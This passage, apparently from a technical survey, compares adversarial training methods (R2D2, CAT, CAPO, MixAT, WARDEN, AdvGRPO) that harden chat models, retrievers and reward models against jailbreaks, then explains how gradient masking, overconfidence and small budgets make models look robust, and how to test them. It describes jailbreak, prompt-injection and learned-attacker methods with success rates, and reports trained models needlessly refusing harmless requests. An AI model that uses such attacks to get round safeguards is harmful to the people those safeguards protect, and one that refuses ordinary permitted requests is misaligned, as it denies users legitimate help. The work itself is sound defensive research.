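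Mazeika and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to train on a fixed set of adversarial prompts, which had negative results. Later researchers therefore looked for an inner adversary that takes little enough compute to run at every update.

Most of them share the same training loss. For a harmful request, the right answer is a refusal, so the training has to make refusals more probable and harmful answers less probable. In simplified form, it minimizes

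$$-\log f_\theta(y \mid \hat{x}) \;+\; \log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid \hat{x}) \;-\; \log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to an answer, $\hat{x}$ is the attacked request, $y$ is a refusal and $\hat{y}$ is the harmful answer the attacker wants. The last term covers ordinary conversations, with requests $x_u$ and good answers $y_u$. Without it, the model could do well by refusing everything. The inner adversary looks for the $\hat{x}$ that makes $\hat{y}$ most probable.

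### Keeping a pool of token attacks

Mazeika and colleagues' method, R2D2, keeps 180 adversarial prompts throughout training and improves them a little at a time. Each update goes as follows:

1. Draw eight prompts at random from the pool.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each prompt, against the model as it currently is.
3. Update the model on these prompts and on ordinary conversations.

Every 50 updates, the method resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. Even a prompt that is never reset gets only about 110 GCG steps over the 500 updates, compared with 500 steps in a normal attack. The inner adversary is therefore fairly weak, but it adapts as the model changes. Training took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU hours, about a tenth of what fresh prompts would have required.

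The researchers trained Mistral 7B this way and compared it with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base. R2D2 made the model more robust against every attack they tried. GCG attacks succeeded on 5.9% of requests, the lowest rate of any model in the study. The rate for Llama 2 7B Chat, which had ordinary safety training, was 31.8%. The improvement was smaller for attacks that work differently from GCG, including PAIR and TAP, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request.

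R2D2 seemed to reduce the model's usefulness only slightly. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, the model got 6.0, and a comparable Mistral chat model got 6.5. But *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) found that the model answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and polite phrasing also got it to answer some harmful requests. The harmful requests in the training data are mostly commands, so the model had partly learned to refuse requests phrased as commands.

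Common tests of a model's knowledge miss this problem because they usually leave out the chat template, the markers that format the input as a conversation. When Xhonneux and colleagues included the template, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions, while ordinary Zephyr refused none.

### Perturbing the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues avoid the token search altogether. Their method, continuous adversarial training or CAT, adds a perturbation to the embedding of every token in the harmful request. It improves the perturbation $\delta$ in ten small steps:

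$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} \log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x + \delta^t)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry. Each token's perturbation must stay within a limit $\epsilon$, which the researchers set at 5% to 30% of the average length of a token embedding, depending on the model. The model then trains on the perturbed request with the loss given above. Computing these perturbations requires the developer's white-box access to the model.

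CAT's ten attack steps take 20 passes through the model, whereas R2D2's five GCG steps take 2,570. One update took 3.2 seconds for CAT and 1,568 seconds for R2D2 on the same kind of GPU. At that speed, CAT's 780 updates would take about 42 minutes.

Xhonneux and colleagues estimate the saving over a whole training run at 299-fold or more. They assume that R2D2 makes 2,000 updates with 32 harmful requests in each, but *HarmBench* reports 500 updates with eight requests in each. With the reported settings, their formula still gives a saving of roughly 20- to 45-fold.

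Their other method, CAPO, uses the same perturbations but needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model being trained with a frozen copy of the original, $f_{\theta_0}$:

$$h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat{y} \mid x)}$$

Training minimizes $(h - \frac{1}{2\beta})^2$, so with $\beta = 0.25$ the target for $h$ is 2. At that target, the odds of a refusal over the harmful answer are $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as high under attack as in the original model without an attack. Because the target is finite, the loss stops pushing the model towards refusal once $h$ reaches it.

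The table shows attack success rates in per cent on 40 HarmBench requests, followed by the share of harmless requests the model answered and its MT-Bench score. AutoDAN is a genetic algorithm that evolves whole prompts.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | None | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 | 8.14 |
| | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 | 7.39 |
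| | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 2B | None | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 100 | 5.76 |
| | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 | 4.64 |
| | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 100 | 4.58 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 | 6.74 |
| | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 | 5.81 |

Embedding training protected all three models against GCG, although it never used real token swaps. Protection against PAIR was much less reliable. CAT made no difference against PAIR on Phi-3-mini and only a small difference on Mistral, probably because rewording a request moves it much further in embedding space than the training perturbations were allowed to.

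Both methods lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.6 to 1.2 points. CAT can also cause needless refusals. A CAT-trained Zephyr refused 217 of the 5,700 exam questions, almost as many as the R2D2 model. The other CAT models refused 20 or fewer.

The robustness seems to come from the perturbations. When the researchers trained Gemma on the same requests with CAPO's loss but no attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points. When they trained it with an attack of one gradient step instead of ten, the rate fell by 62.5 points, so even a very weak embedding attack can work as an inner adversary.

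Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG, and suggest that the embedding attack could replace GCG in testing. But their p-value, 0.0075, is what a correlation that high would give with only four models. The protection also depends on the size limit. An embedding attack without that limit drove the attack loss to zero on every trained model, so an attacker who has the weights can still get around the protection.

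### Adding paraphrases

Paraphrased requests are cheap to make and need no gradients. *MixAT* (2025) uses them as starting points for embedding perturbations. For a request $x$ with a set of paraphrases $\mathcal{R}(x)$, the inner adversary can reach

$$\{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\; \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\,\}$$

The paraphrase rewrites the request substantially, and the perturbation search then tries small changes to the paraphrase. The paraphrases come from PAP, an attack that rewords requests using a fixed list of persuasion strategies. A setting $\alpha$ determines how many training batches start from paraphrases rather than the original requests.

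*MixAT* measures how well a model withstands a varied set of attacks by the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds. This is more useful than the average because an attacker needs only one success. The table gives results for Zephyr 7B in per cent. The "any attack" column also counts TAP, AutoDAN and the plain request. XSTest is a set of safe requests that look harmful.

| Training | GCG | Human-written jailbreaks | PAIR | PAP | Any attack | Harmless answered | XSTest answered |
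|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 100 | 97.5 | 87.5 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 | 0 | 45 | 7.5 | 65 | 77.5 | 30 | 33.6 |
| CAT | 5 | 5 | 42.5 | 40 | 70 | 97.5 | 50.8 |
| Paraphrases only | 55 | 57.5 | 15 | 2.5 | 77.5 | 97.5 | 94.0 |
| Both, kept separate | 10 | 2.5 | 15 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 85 | 47.2 |
| MixAT | 12.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 97.5 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with GCG | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 7.5 | 92.5 | 56.4 |

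R2D2 stopped GCG completely, but at least one other attack still succeeded on more than three-quarters of the requests. CAT, which trains on embedding perturbations, protected the model well against GCG but much less well against PAIR and PAP, and training on paraphrases did the reverse. Training on both covered most of the attacks. Using the two kinds of example separately provided most of this benefit, lowering the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded to 22.5%. Perturbing the paraphrases themselves lowered it further, to 15%, and also reduced needless refusals.

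MixAT takes about as much computing as embedding training alone. Adding GCG prompts to the training halved the worst-case rate but took eight times as much computing, which the researchers consider too much in practice. How much usefulness is lost depends on the model. Llama 3 8B answered 98% of XSTest requests before training, 40% after MixAT and 84.4% after paraphrase training.

Small differences in these tables mean little, because the margin of error with 40 requests is up to about 15 percentage points either way, and results for the same attack vary between studies. Xhonneux and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded against Zephyr on 10% of requests after CAT, and on 40% or 60% after R2D2 (their text and table give different figures). *MixAT* reports the reverse order, with 42.5% after CAT and 7.5% after R2D2. It is therefore unclear whether CAT or R2D2 protects better against PAIR.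 MixAT's perfect score against PAP comes from a test on the kind of attack it trained on, so its results against human-written jailbreaks and GCG are better evidence of how well its robustness transfers.

### Giving more weight to the hardest examples

All these methods average the loss over the examples in a batch, so a few requests on which the model still fails badly can get lost among many easy ones. WARDEN, which Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, introduced, leaves the inner adversary alone and changes only the averaging. It replaces the mean of the losses $L_i$ with

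$$\tau \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{L_i/\tau}\right)$$

Each example's weight in the model update is then proportional to $e^{L_i/\tau}$. Suppose three examples have losses of 1, 1 and 3. With $\tau = 10$, the third gets 38% of the weight, not much more than an equal share. With $\tau = 1$, it gets 79%. WARDEN derives the formula by minimizing the highest average loss that any moderate reweighting of the examples could produce. One version learns $\tau$ along with the model, and another recalculates it for every batch.

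The table shows results for the version that recalculates $\tau$. It lists success rates in per cent, without and with WARDEN, averaged over plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG.

| Model | Base method | Attack success | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | CAPO | 22.6 → 12.1 | 97.5 → 47.5 |
| Mistral 7B | CAPO | 44.1 → 20.6 | 97.5 → 95 |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 10.0 → 5.8 | 100 → 95 |
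| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 10.6 → 6.5 | 97.5 → 97.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 6.3 → 4.5 | 100 → 100 |

WARDEN helped most where the base method left many weaknesses, as with CAPO on Mistral. It also helped on Zephyr, but the model refused more than half of the harmless requests. On Llama 3, the version that learns $\tau$ stopped every attack, but the model answered only 65% of harmless requests.

Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. When Zhang and colleagues used the public code to retrain Llama 3 with CAT, the average attack success rate was 6.3%, compared with 1.3% for a CAT-trained Llama 3 that others had released. That difference is larger than the one WARDEN made.

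The tests also left out PAIR, TAP and PAP, the attacks CAT had been weakest against, so they don't show whether reweighting helps with attacks unlike those in training. There is little reason to expect that it does, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that emphasizing hard examples doesn't guarantee robustness to substantially different attacks.

### Which training protects text scorers

For chat models, researchers have mostly compared finished methods that differ in several ways. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* instead trains the same retriever, reranker and reward model against one kind of attack at a time, then tests each trained model against all the attacks. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeed against the reward model. An inserted-sentence attack succeeds if adding an unrelated sentence to a good answer raises its score.

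| Training | Random edits | HotFlip | Masked-model edits | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Random edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 |
| HotFlip | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| Embedding perturbations | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 |
| Inserted text | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 2.23 |
| Combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

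Judged by attack success rates, training on HotFlip examples helped more against random edits than training on random edits helped against HotFlip. This supports the 2018 claim that white-box examples make better training data, but only for this model and these two attacks, since the retriever resisted HotFlip slightly better after training on random edits.

Masked-model edits succeeded on at least 96% of answers, regardless of how the model was trained. These tests allowed attacks large budgets, so the success rate can hide the benefit of training. Combined training raised the average number of steps a masked-model attack needed from 49 to 83.

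Training on embedding perturbations did little to protect the reward models, although it had worked well against GCG on chat models. The training differed in that the reward models used a single untargeted gradient step. The task may also matter, because a chat model can resist many attacks by learning to refuse a topic, while a reward model has to keep scoring every answer accurately.

As with the reranker, training on random edits, HotFlip or embedding perturbations did little to protect the retriever against inserted sentences. Inserted sentences raised a relevant passage's score in 31.2% of cases without adversarial training, and in 28% to 30% after any of the three kinds of training. Training on inserted text lowered the rate to 10.2%. But it made the reranker slightly easier to attack with HotFlip, which needed 52 steps on average instead of 62.

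To save computation, the combined method applies one randomly chosen type of text edit to each passage (random edits, HotFlip or inserted text) and perturbs the embeddings of the whole batch. It gave the best or nearly the best protection in most tests, and it didn't make the models noticeably worse at their ordinary tasks. Average performance rose from 57.0 to 57.7 for the retriever and from 61.5 to 62.4 for the reranker, and fell from 63.3 to 62.9 for the reward model. The side effects were much greater for chat models, which needlessly refused more requests.

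A reward model can also be attacked in normal use, because a chatbot trained on its scores may learn to exploit its mistakes instead of giving better answers. The chatbot learns from the scores alone, so it is effectively an adaptive black-box attacker. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B once with the combined reward model and once with an ordinary one, then had another language model compare the resulting chatbots. The chatbot trained with the combined model won 46.1% of the comparisons and lost 39.9%. With a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model, it won 46.3% and lost 42.6%. Both differences are statistically significant but small.

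### Training against an attacker that learns

Researchers can also train a language model specifically to write attacks. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a team at Microsoft, train an attacker and a defender together with a method they call AdvGRPO. The attacker writes a prompt for a harmful request, the defender answers, and GPT-4.1 judges how harmful and detailed the answer is. The attacker makes several attempts at each request, and the method compares their rewards:

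$$\hat{A}^{(g)} = \frac{r^{(g)} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r^{(g)}$ is the reward for attempt $g$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all attempts at that request. If four attempts receive rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.8, the successful one gets a value of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6, so the attacker becomes more likely to write prompts like the successful one. If all four fail, the attacker learns nothing from that request.

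The defender learns in the same way but gets a high reward when its answer to an attack is harmless. It also gets rewards for helpful answers to ordinary requests, so it can't maximize its reward by refusing everything. The two models take turns, each training for ten steps while the other stays fixed. The researchers first train the attacker alone, because an untrained attacker rarely succeeds and would give the defender little to learn from.

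The attacker never uses the defender's gradients, even though the researchers have the defender's parameters. Their access lets them run the defender as often as they like and update it in response to the attacks. An outsider could train the attacker without that access. In a separate experiment, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained attackers against GPT-4.1 using only its answers. The best attacker succeeded on 91% of HarmBench requests in conversations of up to five turns.

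The defender in the joint training was Qwen2.5-7B. The table compares joint training with two earlier methods. Self-RedTeam trains one model to play both attacker and defender, and AdvGame trains two models on pairs of better and worse outputs. The first four columns give success rates in per cent on standard sets of harmful prompts. DAN is a collection of jailbreaks shared online.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | XSTest answered |
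|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 95.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 22.0 | 82.8 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 81.2 |
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14-billion attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 93.6 |

AdvGame produced the safest defender, but that defender also refused the most safe requests in XSTest. The AdvGRPO defenders kept nearly all of their usefulness, including their scores on knowledge tests. Training against the larger attacker made the defender more robust on all four sets, which fits the idea that a stronger inner adversary makes a stronger model. It also reduced the share of requests the defender answered in another set of safe requests from 95.6% to 88.8%.

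Another experiment gives weaker support for the same idea. Without the attacker's initial training, the average success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 32.1%, but this average covers only three runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

When used for adversarial training, AdvGRPO's attacker had a weakness similar to GCG's. Over time it came to frame its requests in a narrow set of ways, and two techniques for keeping its output varied didn't solve the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this may be why the defender still failed on about a quarter of the DAN prompts. They suggest rewarding the attacker for new strategies, or adding jailbreaks from other sources to the training.

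The four test sets consist of prompts rather than searches for attacks on the trained defender, and none includes a gradient attack. It is therefore unknown whether training against a learned black-box attacker also protects a model against white-box attacks.

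## When an adversarially trained model only appears robust

An attack may fail on an adversarially trained model because training removed the model's weaknesses, or because the attack can no longer find them. In gradient masking, adversarial examples still exist, but the gradients no longer guide an attack towards them. A test can also miss weaknesses if the model's scores are too extreme to guide a search, the attacker's budget is too small, or the testers reuse attacks made for other models.

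### A flat loss with a cliff nearby

Suppose a classifier is certain of its answer, but one particular edit would make it wrong. Let $t$ measure how far the input has moved along that edit, from 0 for the original text to 1 for the altered text, and suppose that the loss along the way is

$$J(t) = \log\left(1 + e^{40t - 20}\right)$$

At $t = 0$, the loss is about 0.000000002 and its slope is about 0.00000008, so the first-order estimate of the rise over the whole edit is about 0.00000008. The true rise is 20, which lowers the probability of the correct answer to about two in a billion. Nearly all of the rise comes after the halfway point, and the gradient at the start barely reflects it.

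A harmless edit that raises the loss by 0.001 at a steady rate has a first-order estimate more than 10,000 times as high as the damaging edit's. If the text allows many such harmless edits, a gradient attack will fill its shortlist with them and fail. An attack that tries random edits and checks the model's answers doesn't use these estimates, so they can't mislead it. If 2% of the allowed edits are damaging, 100 random tests have an 87% chance of finding at least one.

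A white-box attacker can ignore the gradients and run a black-box search, so the best possible white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box attack. But a particular gradient attack, such as HotFlip or GCG, may be weaker than a black-box attack. If a black-box attack finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, with the same allowed edits and a similar budget, then the gradient attack's low success rate is poor evidence of robustness.

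### Masked gradients in image models and text models

Researchers first described gradient masking in image classifiers. When the attack used in training takes a single step along the gradient, a model can lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by changing its loss surface so that the step does little to raise the loss. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) cites work by Tramèr and colleagues on one-step training for the finding that models can learn to make their gradients point the wrong way.

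Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied defences whose design breaks the gradients. Some of these contain a step with no usable gradient. Others add randomness, so that a gradient from one run doesn't fit the next, or use such long calculations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. They examined nine defences presented as robust to white-box attacks at a 2018 machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on these effects. They replaced the unusable steps with smooth approximations, averaged over the randomness and reformulated the long calculations. These changes broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, and reduced four of them to 0% accuracy.

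Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which uses a multi-step attack to generate training examples, was one of the two defences without masked gradients. It kept 47% accuracy.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- An attack that takes one gradient step does better than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some inputs.
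- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A looser limit on the changes doesn't raise the success rate.

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) uses a counterexample to show that a defence can pass all five tests on the list even when its apparent robustness comes mainly from masked gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes ways to measure it.

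The problem persists in later defences. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) calls gradient masking one of the most common reasons a defence looks effective and later breaks. A plot of that defence's loss showed many spikes, which trap attacks that follow the gradient. Turning off the defence's randomness made the surface much smoother, though a large dip remained.

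One-shot HotFlip training resembles one-step training on images, so a text model might learn the same shortcut. The news classifier doesn't seem to have learned it much, since HotFlip with beam search still succeeded on 69% of items after training.

A black-box attack outperforming a white-box one is also a less reliable sign of gradient masking in text than in images, because the gradient has to estimate the effect of a long jump from one token to another. Masked-model edits beat HotFlip even on reward models that had no adversarial training. A black-box lead that appears or grows after adversarial training is more suspicious, as happened when *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* gave HotFlip examples much more weight in training. The table shows attack success rates against the reward model.

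| Training | HotFlip | Random edits | Masked-model edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 93.3% | 99.3% |
| HotFlip, strong setting | 42.0% | 30.3% | 89.7% |

The lead of masked-model edits over HotFlip grew from 4 to 48 percentage points. But gradient masking can't explain why random edits, which use no gradients, became even less successful than HotFlip. More likely, the model became more robust to strange tokens and typos, but its training hardly covered the more natural text that masked-model edits produce. The researchers don't describe the result as gradient masking. A black-box search limited to HotFlip's token replacements would be a cleaner test for it.

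### Extreme confidence hides the signal

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) identifies a form of masking in text classifiers that also affects black-box attacks. This masking comes from miscalibration, a mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

A classifier computes a raw score $l_c$, called a logit, for each class $c$ and turns the logits into probabilities with softmax:

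$$P(c \mid x; T) = \frac{e^{l_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{l_i/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. A lower temperature makes the model more confident but never changes its answer, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps them in the same order.

Suppose the correct class leads the only other class by 4.0 before an attack, and the attacker needs several edits to overturn that lead. The table shows the probability of the correct class after one edit. The last column uses 32-bit arithmetic, in which the largest number below 1 is about 0.99999994.

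| Edit | Lead of the correct class | Probability, $T = 1$ | Probability, $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 0.982 | 1 |
| A | 3.5 | 0.971 | 1 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.881 | 1 |

At the normal temperature, an attacker can see that edit B is the better start. At $T = 0.1$, every probability rounds to 1, so both edits seem useless. A gradient attack has the same difficulty because the slope of the probability with respect to the lead falls from about 0.018 to about $4 \times 10^{-17}$.

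An attacker who can read the logits can undo this. They choose a temperature that makes the model's confidence match its accuracy on ordinary labelled texts, divide the logits by it, and attack the rescaled copy. Rescaling never changes the model's answer, so a text that fools the copy also fools the original.

Raina and colleagues tested this on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, using short film reviews. The table gives percentage accuracy under attack before and after rescaling. The DeepWordBug attack edits characters. DDi-AT is an adversarial training method from image research that includes gradient normalization, which rescales the gradients used to update the model's parameters.

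| Model | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 18 → 18 | 20 → 20 |
| Same model, made overconfident | 54 → 18 | 66 → 22 |
| Ordinary training with gradient normalization | 47 → 19 | 59 → 21 |
| DDi-AT | 57 → 18 | 67 → 23 |
| Embedding perturbations with gradient normalization | 58 → 18 | 67 → 26 |
| Embedding perturbations | 20 → 20 | 26 → 26 |
| DeepWordBug examples added beforehand | 22 → 22 | 37 → 37 |

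Under DeepWordBug, DDi-AT seemed to more than triple the model's accuracy, but almost all of the gain vanished after rescaling. Gradient normalization produced most of this apparent gain without any adversarial examples, by raising the model's average confidence from 97% to almost 100%. The adversarial training methods without normalization improved accuracy less, but their gains remained after rescaling. On AG's News, overconfidence similarly raised accuracy under DeepWordBug from 46% to 88% without changing any answers on clean text.

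A test without rescaling can even favour the worse model. With three gradient steps in its inner adversary, DDi-AT scored 67% under DeepWordBug before rescaling and 23% after it. With seven steps, it scored 45% and then 31%. The stronger inner adversary produced the more robust model, but an ordinary test would have ranked it lower. (The 45% varied widely between training runs.)

Raina and colleagues tested whether overconfidence disrupts the search by comparing how TextFooler ranked each review's words on the ordinary model and on its overconfident copy. The average rank correlation was only 0.29, even though the two models always give the same answer. With two classes, changing the temperature can't reorder the exact probabilities, so much of this disagreement probably comes from rounding.

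All four attacks in these experiments work from the model's outputs. Raina and colleagues call DeepWordBug a white-box attack, but the title of the paper that introduced it calls it black-box. The experiments therefore show the effect only for black-box attacks. The formula implies that it also holds for gradient attacks, but the experiments don't test this. They also cover only small classifiers, not chat models.

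DDi-AT was sometimes less accurate under attacks that had less access to it, which was another warning sign. Its accuracy was 49% on DeepWordBug examples transferred from the ordinary model, but 67% when the attack ran on DDi-AT itself. Transferred examples also did more damage with two of the other three attacks. But a transfer test alone would still have made DDi-AT look about twice as robust as it was.

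Very low confidence can also hide the signal an attack relies on. When Raina and colleagues raised the temperature until the model reported almost exactly 50% confidence for every review, accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20% to 32%. Matching confidence to accuracy barely helped the attacker in this case, but searching directly for the temperature at which the attack did the most damage brought accuracy back down to 22%.

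Using a high temperature during training, rather than afterwards, gave some real protection. The model learns to push its logits further apart to compensate, so an attacker has to shift them more to change the prediction. Training at a temperature of 200 gave 35% accuracy under DeepWordBug after rescaling, compared with 21% at the normal temperature, and lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point. On a set of tweets, however, a higher training temperature made almost no difference.

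### A small budget makes a model look safer

A test can also stop too early, even when the model's gradients and scores are informative. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* shows this with a retriever trained heavily on random edits. The table gives the success rate of random-edit attacks at two budgets, where the budget is the number of altered texts the attacker can try.

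| Retriever | Up to 8,192 texts | Up to 131,072 texts |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| Strong random-edit training | 9.3% | 78.0% |

With the small budget, training seems to reduce the success rate by 87%. With 16 times the budget, the reduction is only 22%.

Step counts help explain the difference. With the large budget, training raised the average number of attack steps from 63 to 263. The small budget allows at most 128 steps, which is enough for many attacks on the ordinary model but too few for most attacks on the trained one.

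The training still made attacks take at least four times as many steps, and the true factor is higher because failed attacks count as only 512 steps. The extra steps help protect a system that limits queries, but they matter much less if the attacker can run the model on their own hardware. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that can be broken with a day of computing on a GPU cluster shouldn't count as secure just because attacking it takes effort.

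### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Researchers often test defences for chat models on a fixed list of prompts that worked against earlier models. Such a list can miss the new model's own weaknesses, just as old TextFooler examples missed those of the adversarially trained IMDB classifier. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account.

Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, including some trained on attack examples, and exceeded 90% success against most of them. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

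They argue that training on fixed or weak attacks doesn't generalize, and that only training that optimises the perturbations inside the training loop has produced meaningful robustness, and only to the kinds of attack it optimised. The evidence they cite that such training works comes from images. The 12 defences they tested don't include R2D2, CAT or MixAT, the methods for chat models that come closest to this kind of training. They did break Data Sentinel, a detector trained with a min-max objective, which suggests that the protection can be narrow even when training includes an adversary.

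*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of the same defences against both static and adaptive attacks to measure the gap between the results. These defences are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in web pages, emails or other data that an AI agent retrieves. The static attacks used fixed templates, while the adaptive ones changed their text based on what the agent did, without using gradients.

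For each defence, the researchers compared the highest success rate of any static attack with the highest of any adaptive attack. On Qwen3-4B, the static rate averaged 21.7% and the adaptive rate 41.8%. The gap was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, at 11.5 percentage points. Some defences with low static rates did much worse against adaptive attacks, which succeeded in up to half of cases.

Part of the gap may come from the choice of test cases. The static attacks used 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks used only 40, drawn from a "vulnerable subset". Running both kinds of attack on the same 40 cases would have given a fairer comparison.

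He and colleagues also trained a defence, RETA. They first trained an attacker against a frozen model, rewarding it for varied strategies, and then trained the defender on the resulting attacks. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases, averaging 2.9% on one model and 3.8% on the other. This is some evidence against Nasr and colleagues' interpretation, because the training attacks were developed against a frozen model and didn't adapt to the defender as it learned. However, RETA's designers ran the tests themselves, and all six test attacks were black-box.

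### How to test a trained model

A good test of an adversarially trained text model should account for all these ways of missing weaknesses. Testers should also run each of the following steps on a version of the model trained without adversarial examples, because an attack that fails on both versions may just be weak.

1. Use a stronger attack than the inner adversary. If training used one-shot HotFlip edits, for example, the test can use beam search and check the exact loss of its candidates. It should run on the trained model itself.
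2. Compare attacks with and without gradients, using the same allowed edits and the same amount of computing. One way is to replace the gradient with random numbers, as Ben-Tov and Sharif did in RAL. If the gradient helps on the ordinary model but not on the trained one, training may have masked it. Examples transferred from the ordinary model provide another check.
3. Rescale the outputs before attacking. Testers can fit the temperature to clean, labelled texts and also search for the temperature at which the attack does most damage. They should then confirm every adversarial example on the original model.
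4. Raise the budget in stages and report the success rate at each one. If the rate is still climbing at the largest budget, the test hasn't found the model's limit. Testers should also loosen the limit on edits until the attack can rewrite the whole text. If it still fails, the attack is at fault, because some other text must get a different answer.
5. Try kinds of edit that were absent from training, such as scrambled words, look-alike characters, inserted sentences and paraphrases. Alongside the result for each attack, testers should report the share of inputs on which at least one attack succeeds, as *MixAT* does.

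For chat models, people should try to break the defence as well. In a subset of the tests by Nasr and colleagues, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

A model that passes every step may still have undiscovered weaknesses. When the rules allow few enough edits, testers can remove this doubt by running the model on every permitted text, as Huang and colleagues did.
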